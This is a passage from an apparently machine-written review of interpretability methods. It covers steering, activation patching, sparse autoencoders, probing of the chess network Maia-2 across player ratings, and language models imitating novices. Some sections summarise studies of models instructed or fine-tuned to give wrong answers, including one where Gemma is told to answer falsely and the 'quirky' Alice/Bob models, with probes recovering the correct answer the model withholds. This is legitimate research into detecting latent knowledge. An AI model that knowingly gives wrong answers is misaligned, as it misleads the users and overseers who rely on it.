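| Gemma-2-9B | User expertise | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
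| Gemma-2-9B | Fitting résumé | 71.4 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | User expertise | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fitting résumé | 2.7 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

A direction built from users' descriptions of themselves therefore affects decisions about job applicants, but it is less clear whether it does so by representing expertise. The study did not compare it with a random direction of equal size. Directions for other qualities also affected hiring. In Llama-3-8B, steering down along "collaboration" cut hiring to 85.4%, and steering down along "adaptability" cut it to 88.5%. Most of these directions are similar, so part of the effect may come from a general representation of the candidate as good. The direction might also make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question, which could be tested by steering it on unrelated yes/no questions.

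The models' unsteered decisions also provide evidence. If a model normally relies on the direction, the candidates it hires should score higher on it than those it rejects. In Gemma-2-2B, the hired candidates scored only slightly higher, at 35.07 against 34.84. In Llama-3-8B, the rejected candidates scored slightly higher. Steering Llama along the direction changes its decisions, but the direction doesn't explain its unsteered decisions. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that Llama relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

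They built the direction mainly to look for hidden bias. They added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to a work question and compared the expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, users who called themselves White or Black scored higher than those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian. In Gemma-2-9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users scored high. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but high-income users got more complex answers in most professions.

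When the user also named a relevant profession, the gaps in expertise score shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but they often grew in Gemma-2-9B.

Fuentes and Mueller infer that tests of behaviour alone underestimate bias. On the work questions, the activations differ between groups in ways that the answers mostly don't. But a word like "Hispanic" changes the activations in many ways, and some of that change may fall along the expertise direction even if the model doesn't rate the user's competence differently. A more direct test would steer along that direction by exactly the gap between two groups. That gap may be too small to affect an answer.

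The hiring results support the inference less well. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by the race or gender that a candidate's name suggested. According to the paper's main text, the internal signals did differ, but the appendix shows no significant differences in the scores either. In Gemma-2-2B, the average scores of the four groups ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

### Copying activations from another run

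Steering requires someone to choose a strength. Activation patching avoids this by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer that counts objects. The network answered 2 for a picture of a small square and a rectangle, and 1 for a picture of only the square. When the researchers copied the square's middle-layer activation from the first run into the second, the answer changed to 2. Copying in the opposite direction changed 2 to 1. The square was present in both pictures, so by the middle layers its activation must have held information about the rest of the picture that the network used in its answer.

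Copying a whole activation transfers everything in it. To transfer one property, a researcher can copy only the part that lies along the probe's direction. Suppose the target is a board where the queen is safe, with activation (1, 2, 1) and a "queen attacked" score of 2. The source is a board where the queen is attacked, with activation (5, 3, 1) and a score of 5. Raising the target's score to 5 along the probe's direction means adding (2, 1, 2), which gives (3, 3, 3) and leaves the rest of the target's activation unchanged. If the network's move changes, the network can use what lies along that direction.

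Copying between two boards that both have attacked queens is a useful control because it should leave the move roughly unchanged. Copying along a random direction is another.

The obvious way to compare an expert and a novice condition is to copy activations from the expert run into the novice run on the same board. Copying the whole activation would also transfer the rating or the assigned character. Even copying only the part that represents the attack may, like steering, supply something the novice run had lost.

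### Turning features up and down

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features. The training examples are unlabeled, so after training, researchers guess what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it. They can then delete the feature by subtracting $f_i d_i$, or amplify it by multiplying $f_i$ by a number greater than 1.

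Amplifying a feature has an advantage over steering or copying for testing what a novice condition still encodes: it can't supply a missing feature, because multiplying zero gives zero. If amplifying the feature brings back the expert's move, the novice run probably already contained something correlated with the attack. The feature should also be inactive on boards where the queen is safe, because a feature that is active on every board can't distinguish boards with the attack from those without it.

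Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true/false questions incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the same activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" would respond to a tiny change in the feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

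They then deleted sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. The evaluation set had 1,600 statements, and the figures below are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

| Deleted from the activations | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting how strongly they fire | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
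| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the strongest predicted effect | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Deleting the 16 features closest to the probe's direction had half the effect of deleting the 16 that ranked high on both lists, even though it removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%) and changed the probe's own score more. So a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter to the model.

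The paper's title suggests a wider gap than its results show. Deleting the probe's whole direction had the largest effect in the table, so this probe had found something the model uses. When the team accounted for how strongly each feature fires, 16 features recovered nearly all of that effect. The failure was in one way of interpreting the probe. All the main results come from one model and one layer.

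It is also unclear what the features do. In a test on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710. Deleting the shared features flipped 86 of those answers (12%) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (4%) to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features push the answer toward "True". The proportions still differ, but much less than the counts, because there were few "False" answers to flip. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the deletion did not make the model more honest.

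Sparse autoencoders have not replaced simple probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two on a large collection of classification tasks and, according to Saurez and colleagues' summary, found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple linear methods. The features also miss part of each activation. In the Gemma study, activations rebuilt from the features had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. Features are most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, since a probe can only find a property that someone has labelled.

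### A probe whose direction had no effect

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) found a sharper separation in Minerva-7B, a language model trained largely on Italian text. They presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt stated the falsehood and asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the 25 wrong. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it for 18.

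In 25 of the 29 errors, the researchers could still find the right answer in the model's activations. They converted the activations in layers 19 to 29 into scores for every word in the vocabulary, and the correct name was among the top ten. They then removed various directions from those activations and let the model answer again.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
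|---|---|---|
| The false name | 11 | 22 |
| The true name | 0 | 12 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| A probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers produced after removing either the false-name direction or the random direction, without knowing which had been removed. Removing the false-name direction also made three answers worse.

The probe, trained on 640 other prompts to tell true premises from false ones, was 77% accurate at layer 10. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to read a content doesn't imply control over what the model writes. The principle is sound, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The removal took place in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate, and the model may already have used the information by then.

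The probe and the false name also encode different things. Deleting the direction for a name makes the model less likely to write that name. When the researchers deleted the direction for the true name on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers. Deleting a general signal that "this premise is false" would give the model no particular reason to write "Paris". If anything, a model that relied on such a signal to correct people should do worse without it. Also, 18 of the 25 cases came from the same type of prompt, so the 11 corrections mostly concern falsehoods that a question takes for granted.

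In other models, the effect of an intervention also depends on the layer, and a probe can succeed at layers where intervening fails. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes that read the whole activation could tell spatial from logical problems about equally well throughout Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but interventions along a single direction worked only in a small region around layer 5. In BAGEL, another model the paper tested, the information was readable in particular layers, but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

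### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the toy language model, beginners' sentences scored 2 on average along the expertise direction and experts' sentences scored 5. Fuentes and Mueller mostly used a strength of 5, which means adding five times the gap between the two averages. In the toy model, this would raise a beginner's sentence from 2 to 17, far beyond any expert's. If some unit in a later layer does nothing until the score passes 8, the intervention would activate it even though it has never been active on real text, and it may change the answer. Fuentes and Mueller chose their strengths partly by checking that the text stayed fluent, which would expose a broken model but would not reveal such a unit.

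*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that steering-like changes, sparse autoencoders and copying along learned directions all pushed activations away from their natural range. Some experiments in the field multiply features by as much as 15. Copying can also push activations out of range, because it can combine values that never occur together. For example, if all natural activations lie within 1 unit of the origin, copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the origin.

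An intervention that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, as when it lies in their null space. Grant and colleagues worry about cases where the intervention activates a hidden pathway and the output still matches the researcher's prediction.

A common safeguard is to compare the changed activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations had between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, about the range found between ordinary trials. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes another approach, moving activations along the curve on which natural ones lie. If the days of the week formed a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut through the empty middle, but a path around the ring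 would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well such safeguards detect a hidden pathway. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They could then switch a pathway off to see which interventions had depended on it. They made about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she".

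On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural activations did worse than chance at identifying successes that ran through a planted pathway (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because those interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Methods that search for a direction until copying along it gives the expected answer were especially vulnerable to planted pathways. With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of these methods' successes on this task came mostly from the pathways.

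As a better check, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every downstream unit within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. The check worked well when the hidden pathway drove some units outside their usual range, but poorly when each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination was abnormal.

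In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one demanding test, where the search had to avoid the directions known to carry the singular or plural. So the problem looks rare in most ordinary cases, but the check could have missed pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

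### Comparing effects between conditions

Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a direction can influence behaviour, not as an explanation of how the behaviour normally arises. Llama's hiring decisions illustrate the difference. The evidence that a network normally uses the direction is stronger if removing it impairs the behaviour and if natural variation along it predicts what the network does.

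Researchers who compare an expert with a novice need these results for both. Suppose that removing "queen attacked" changes a chess network's move on 40% of boards at a high rating and on 5% at a low one, and that probes detect the attack equally well at both ratings. This would roughly fit the second hypothesis, that the novice encodes the attack without using it.

But the number of changed moves also depends on how close the decision was. If the probability of the network's preferred move falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the only alternative rises to 0.55, the move changes, whereas an equally large fall from 0.80 to 0.70 leaves it the same. No answer flipped in two of Tiwari and colleagues' twelve categories of statement, and they suspected this kind of effect there. Comparing the shift in probabilities avoids part of the problem. Each condition also needs its own random directions, because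 a low rating could make the network less sensitive to every kind of change.

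## Chess networks conditioned on player skill

To compare an expert with a novice, researchers need to measure skill, judge each answer and know which contents are present in the input, all of which are fairly easy in chess. Ratings measure skill, and Tang and colleagues note that a lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about 75% of the time. Engines such as Stockfish, which play better than any person, can judge the moves. A short program can read many contents directly from the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3, so identifying them is not a matter of opinion, as rating a learner's essay can be. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) defines a board property as a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0.

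Suppose a black knight on c6 attacks White's queen on d4, which nothing defends, and White's rook could take a pawn elsewhere. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Moving the queen to safety might leave White at +100. If the rook takes the pawn instead, Black takes the queen, and White might be at −700. Jiao and colleagues convert a score of $cp$ centipawns into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

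$$W(cp) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,cp}}$$

The queen move gives White a 59% chance of winning, and the pawn capture gives 7%. Jiao and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, so taking the pawn is a blunder.

### AlphaZero at different stages of training

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined copies of its network taken throughout a training run of a million steps. The early copies are novices simply because they have had less training.

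The team trained probes for human chess concepts at every layer of every copy. Layer zero, which is the raw input, and step zero, which is an untrained network, serve as controls. For many concepts, probes did poorly on both controls, and they often stayed poor until around step 32,000, when they improved sharply. In the later copies, scores rose over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off.

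The researchers also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between the copies before he saw these results. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material. That copy lost all 100 of its games against the copy from step 32,000.

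In AlphaZero, weak play often went together with poor encoding of human concepts, but not always. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero became even stronger. A strong network may stop using a human concept or replace it with something more useful, so a lower probe score does not necessarily mean weaker play.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) added behavioural tests to find out whether a network also uses such concepts, working with a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. By the end of training, probes could find the useful concepts in the network, and the system could use them to win games.

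### A model that inferred its players were weak

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on the text of 16 million games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" alone, without the rules, a board or the players' ratings.

Linear probes on the larger, 16-layer model identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% in an untrained model of the same design. Other probes distinguished White players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in the untrained model. The model had apparently learned to estimate skill because a player's strength helps to predict the next move.

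Karvonen then tested whether the model used what the probes had found. On 5,000 boards, he removed a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting that piece's direction, while leaving the text of the game unchanged. Before the change, about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, since the model often tried to move it. After the change, 92% were legal.

To find a skill direction, he subtracted the model's average activation in 2,000 low-rated games from its average in 2,000 high-rated ones. He then added or subtracted this direction while the 16-layer model played Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo. The table shows the model's win rate, counting draws as half a win.

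| Starting position | Unsteered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, games started from a board scrambled by random moves. The unsteered model played badly, and adding the skill direction raised its win rate by a factor of 2.6. This result is more interesting than the first row because almost any disturbance could make a model play worse, but few would make it play so much better. Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicted weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-rated.

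If that is right, the model played at a novice level without being instructed to, and it still had much of its ability. The probe's output is only moderate evidence, however, because the probe was trained to sort human games into two groups and had to put these very strange games into one of them. The average difference between high-rated and low-rated games may also reflect things other than skill, such as the kinds of position that strong players tend to reach.

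### How the rating enters Maia-2

Maia-2 takes the rating as a separate input, so researchers can change it without changing the board. The network first processes the board through 12 convolutional layers, which don't receive the rating. These layers produce eight grids of numbers, and the network turns each grid into a token. The eight tokens pass through two transformer blocks, and the rating enters at the attention step in each block.

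In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Maia-2 has 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and it learns a vector for each. It adds a version of this vector, $s_e$, to the queries:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(Q+s_e)K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. For example, suppose a token has the query (2, 0) and can read from two other tokens. One carries information about threats and has the key (1, 0), and the other carries information about possible captures and has the key (0, 1). Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the query's dot products with the keys are 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a low rating adds (−2, 2) to the query, it becomes (0, 2)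 and the weights swap. The token then takes in mostly information about captures, although the information about threats is still available.

Jiao and colleagues ran positions from Lichess through the network at all 11 levels, giving both players the same rating. They selected 2.28 million positions in which the predicted move changed from a worse move to the engine's best move as the rating rose, and never changed back. From these, they kept the 1,147,280 in which the predicted move at the lowest level was a blunder. Tang and colleagues had earlier described one such change, in a puzzle where the right move gives immediate checkmate. Maia-2's probability for that move rose steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move became the network's first choice at 1500.

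Suppose Maia-2's prediction for the board with the attacked queen changes in the same way, from White taking the pawn at ratings below 1500 to White moving the queen at 1500 and above.

### Probing for 172 concepts

Jiao and colleagues wrote programs to label 172 concepts, 128 of which concern a single square. For instance, the d4 threat concept is true if the player to move has a piece on d4 and the opponent attacks it more times than the player defends it. On the example board, the piece has one attacker and no defender, so the label is 1. The other 44 concepts cover the safety of kings and queens, forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins, and features such as having two bishops.

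The concepts are relevant to the blunders. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move resolved at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

The team trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, rating level and transformer block. The positions and labels were the same at every rating, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would score 50%. They then tested each probe at the other ratings without retraining it.

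| Where the probe was trained and tested | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating level, average | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Different rating levels, average | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Trained at the highest, tested at the lowest | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Trained at the lowest, tested at the highest | 94.7% | 94.3% |

For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 levels. On the example board, a probe for the threat to d4 should succeed whether the network then saves or loses the queen.

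Because the probes transferred successfully, the network probably doesn't represent these concepts very differently at low ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating had an error rate of about 4% at that rating and about 7% at the lowest. The gap grew smoothly with the difference in rating, so the representation does change slightly.

The 96% accuracy is less clear evidence that the network encodes threats, because of how the team chose the negative examples. A board counts as negative for the d4 threat if the player's piece on d4 is adequately defended or if the player has no piece there. Jiao and colleagues don't describe balancing these two cases. If the player had a piece on d4 in only a tenth of the negative boards, a probe that detected only the presence of that piece would score 95%. The network could then lose much of its information about threats at low ratings with little effect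 on the probe's score. A better test would use only boards where the player has a piece on d4. However, accuracy was also stable for the 44 other concepts, many of which don't depend on whether one square is occupied.

### Whether the architecture explains the result

All 172 concepts are fixed functions of the board, and Maia-2 has already processed the board when the rating arrives. The transformer blocks then add their output to what is there. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation that the probes read at rating $e$ is

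$$z_e(B) = p(B) + u_e(B)$$

where $p(B)$ comes from the convolutional layers and $u_e(B)$ is what the transformer blocks have added. The first term is identical at every rating. If the threat to the queen can be read from $p(B)$, a low rating can hide it only by adding something that interferes with it. Nothing in the task of predicting weak players' moves obviously rewards the network for doing that.

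Maia-2's training favors keeping some concepts. Tang and colleagues trained the network to list the legal moves at every rating, as an extra output computed from the same final activation as the move prediction. Nine of the 172 concepts are defined by the legal captures of the player to move, such as whether that player can take the opponent's queen.

The obvious control is to probe $p(B)$ itself. If probes already score 96% there, the transformer blocks have merely passed the concepts along. Jiao and colleagues report no such probes in their appendices, nor any on the raw board or an untrained network. Without those last two controls, it is hard to say how much of the 96% comes from training. They matter less for comparing ratings, because a concept that is easy to read from the raw board would be equally easy to read at every level.

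Tang and colleagues had already run the control on $p(B)$ for a few concepts, using 500,000 random positions. Probes on $p(B)$ necessarily score the same at every rating. After the transformer blocks, scores for whether the player has two bishops and whether the player can capture the queen were also flat across ratings, which agrees with the later study.

After the transformer blocks, probes read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones. The same was true of Stockfish's bonuses and penalties for how well the pieces are placed. Both were harder to read after the blocks than before them, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection.

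The transformer blocks can therefore make some information harder to read at low ratings, so the 172 concepts would not necessarily have remained stable. But Jiao and colleagues left out concepts that require an engine's evaluation, because they wanted exact labels that depend only on the current board. This excluded the information for which the earlier study had found a difference. Together, the studies suggest that Maia-2 conditioned on a low rating keeps simple facts about the board and partly loses, or recodes, the assessment of who is winning.

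An architectural explanation limits what the finding implies for other networks. A network that received the rating at its first layer could learn to compute fewer facts about the board for weak players, but Maia-2 has no opportunity to do so. The explanation doesn't make the finding false, since a network that can't easily lose some content still has it.

### Retraining only the output layer

Maia-2's final linear layer turns the last activation into a score for every possible move. It holds about 8% of the network's weights and does not receive the player's rating directly. Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained this layer to choose the best move. The frozen part produces the same activations as before, so any improvement must come from information already present in the activations produced at low ratings.

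The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. A position qualified for a concept if it contained the concept, the best move addressed it, and the lowest-rated move was a blunder that did not address it. They excluded the other 101 concepts, which each had fewer than 500 qualifying positions. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in new positions.

| Rating | Original output layer | Retrained output layer |
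|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

At the ratings where the network had originally chosen the wrong move, blunders fell from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%. The share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%.

The new output layer may have learned to play well on low-rated activations from the correct moves used to retrain it. To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of output layers on activations from the highest rating only. Maia-2 already chose the best move at that rating in every selected position, so the labels were its own predictions. These layers chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, even though they had never been trained on low-rated activations.

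Suppose the final activation for the example board contains two relevant numbers. The first, $t$, is 1 if the queen is under threat and 0 if it is safe, regardless of rating. The second, $r$, is 0 at a high rating and −2 at a low one. The original layer gives the queen move a score of $2t + r$ and always gives the pawn capture a score of 1.

| Condition | Original score, $2t + r$ | Retrained score, $4t + r$ | Score with a bonus, $2t + r + 2$ |
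|---|---|---|---|
| High rating, queen threatened | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| High rating, queen safe | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low rating, queen threatened | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low rating, queen safe | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The original layer selects the queen move only in the first row, where the move's score is above 1. Further training at the high rating might raise the weight on $t$ from 2 to 4, simply because this makes correct answers more certain. The layer then also selects the queen move at the low rating when the queen is under threat. The novice activation already contained the information, but the original layer gave it too little weight to overcome $r$.

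In the last column, the new layer gets the same improvement in a less impressive way. It has learned to add 2 points to any move of the piece on d4, whether or not that piece is threatened. This also saves the queen at the low rating, but it makes a high-rated player move a queen that is safe. The 71 layers could have learned rules like this, because each was trained only on positions where its concept was present and mattered.

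Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on the positions chosen for other concepts. From the second rating band upward, the retrained layers did worse on these positions than the original layer. The researchers correctly conclude that the retrained layers had not simply become better at chess in general. But a layer that had learned to move the piece on d4 at every opportunity would also do worse on these positions. Testing the layers on boards where the piece on d4 is safe would show whether they had learned the concept or only this habit. The habit is unlikely to account for the whole gain, since a threatened queen usually has several places to go and the layer had to choose the best one.

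When the researchers choose which of the 71 layers to apply, they also give the network information about which concept matters on the board. A real position may contain a dozen threats and captures, and part of a strong player's skill is knowing which one to deal with. The novice activations may represent every threat without ranking them by importance, which would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that low ratings make the overall evaluation harder to read. A single output layer trained on all the concepts together would have to identify the relevant one without this information.

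Maia-2's original output layer is the same at every rating, so changes to that layer can't explain its weak moves. The final activations must differ between ratings in some way that lowers the score of the best move, like $r$ in the example. Retraining shows that a different layer can overcome this difference, but Jiao and colleagues are careful not to claim that it identifies the difference.

### Turning up the network's own features

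The second intervention changes the network's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on what the second transformer block adds to the residual stream. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well each one alone separated boards with the concept from boards without it. They then multiplied the strength of the best few features by 2, 5, 10 or 20 and let the network choose its move.

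On the example board, doubling $t$ from 1 to 2 raises the low-rated score for the queen move from 0 to 2, which is enough to save the queen. If the low-rated activation had lost the information about the threat, doubling $t$ would not restore it.

In the lowest rating band, applying this procedure to the chosen features raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while applying it to random features raised the share only to 16.3%. At the ratings where the network had been wrong, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 32.1% with the chosen features and to 47.3% with random ones.

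This result is the best evidence that Maia-2 at a low rating contains information about threats that has too little influence on its moves. The method adds no new weights, and the comparison with random features shows that disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the gain. However, the gain is much smaller than from retraining, and the researchers again knew which concept mattered. For each concept and rating, they also chose the number of features and the strength that most often produced the best move on the training positions. Multiplying a feature by 20 may take the activations well outside their natural range.

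Steering, unlike retraining the output layer, could have changed how well the network encodes the concepts, so the team applied its earlier probes to the steered activations. Average probe accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points, and the team treats any change under 1 point as practically none. The rise is larger than the typical variation between ratings but far too small to explain the 28-point gain in best moves.

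### Concepts that need looking ahead

Jiao and colleagues interpret their results mainly as evidence that Maia-2 retains information about the measured concepts across ratings but uses it differently at each. They don't claim that this is the only way the network adapts to skill, or that language models work the same way. Tang and colleagues now recommend a newer network, Maia-3, for new projects, and no one has yet repeated the analysis on it.

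They also acknowledge that all 172 concepts can be computed from the current board. None requires planning several moves ahead, which accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak players. On the example board, a strong player might leave the queen under attack because they see a checkmate three moves later. A network could encode the threat to the queen perfectly at every rating but represent the checkmate only at high ratings.

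There is some reason to expect plans to differ from threats to one square. In AlphaZero, most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested became easier to read only until about halfway through the network. An opponent's threat of checkmate on the next move, which takes one move of lookahead to detect, kept becoming easier to read in later layers. If Maia-2 also computes such consequences late, it may do so in the transformer blocks, after the rating enters the network. A low rating could then prevent the network from computing them at all. Testing this would require reliable labels for plans, which are harder to define than a threat to one square.

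## Language models playing characters who know less or believe otherwise

Maia-2 learned from millions of games to imitate weak players. A language model usually gets only an instruction, such as to answer like a child, and it often fails to make a child's mistakes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) gave six models reading tests that Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had already taken. The prompt asked for the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that such a pupil "may not always answer correctly".

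| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% |
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty that arises when developers train models to be broadly capable and users then ask them to show partial knowledge.

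The scores suggest that the instruction leaves the model's abilities intact, since a model that could no longer draw inferences from a text probably wouldn't get 97% right. But they can't show much about retained knowledge, because the answers are in the texts and the tests depend more on reading than on stored facts. A model that answers correctly also isn't behaving like a novice, so there is little novice behaviour to explain. When it answers wrongly, its score doesn't show whether its activations still encode the right answer.

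Even if a model scored exactly like the pupils, its score wouldn't show whether it lacked the information to answer correctly. Balog and Bakken lowered scores in two ways. In one, they changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils', so the model had found the right answers that they replaced. In the other, they let the model note at most four facts from the text, then took the text away before it answered. With only its notes, the model often lacked the information it needed, and Llama's average came within 3.7 percentage points of the pupils'.

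The training that turns models into assistants may also explain the high scores. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training. People's replies in conversations were about as predictable to the models as the models' own replies before the training, but much less predictable afterwards. The experiment concerned the wording of conversations, not knowledge, but a tendency to give helpful, correct answers could similarly persist when a model plays a child.

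Results in mathematics are mixed. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found that prompted models imitated real students poorly, and that further training helped but left much room for improvement. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that the average results of simulated classes correlated with those of real pupils, though models that are good at mathematics may struggle to imitate weak pupils. Prompts can also lower models' test scores, but *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the lower-scoring models did not reliably make learners' typical errors.

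### Models that err only for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) looked for the right answer in models' activations while the models made errors they had been trained to make, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The team fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. On the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

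The team trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The probes could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on Alice's prompts. Bob's prompts separate them. In the middle layers, the probes mostly identified the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes identified the answer the model was about to give instead.

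The hardest test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method had an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to find the correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and one trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the difference between them. When the researchers did not restrict training to easy questions, it recovered 89%.

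Some of these tasks made the models likely to compute the correct answer even when answering as Bob. To apply Bob's rule for addition, a model has to work out the true sum first. The name also came after the sum in those prompts, so the model processed the numbers before it could tell whose answer to give, much as Maia-2 processes the board before it receives the rating. The sentence task is better evidence, because the name came first and Bob's rule doesn't require understanding either sentence. The best method still recovered 86% of the difference on hard questions in that task. But fine-tuning had also taught each model to answer correctly for Alice in otherwise identical prompts, which may have encouraged it to compute the correct answer whichever name appeared.

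### Characters with beliefs of their own

Sturgeon and colleagues studied characters whose errors form part of a worldview. Their 15 main characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a difference between them should reflect the character's views.

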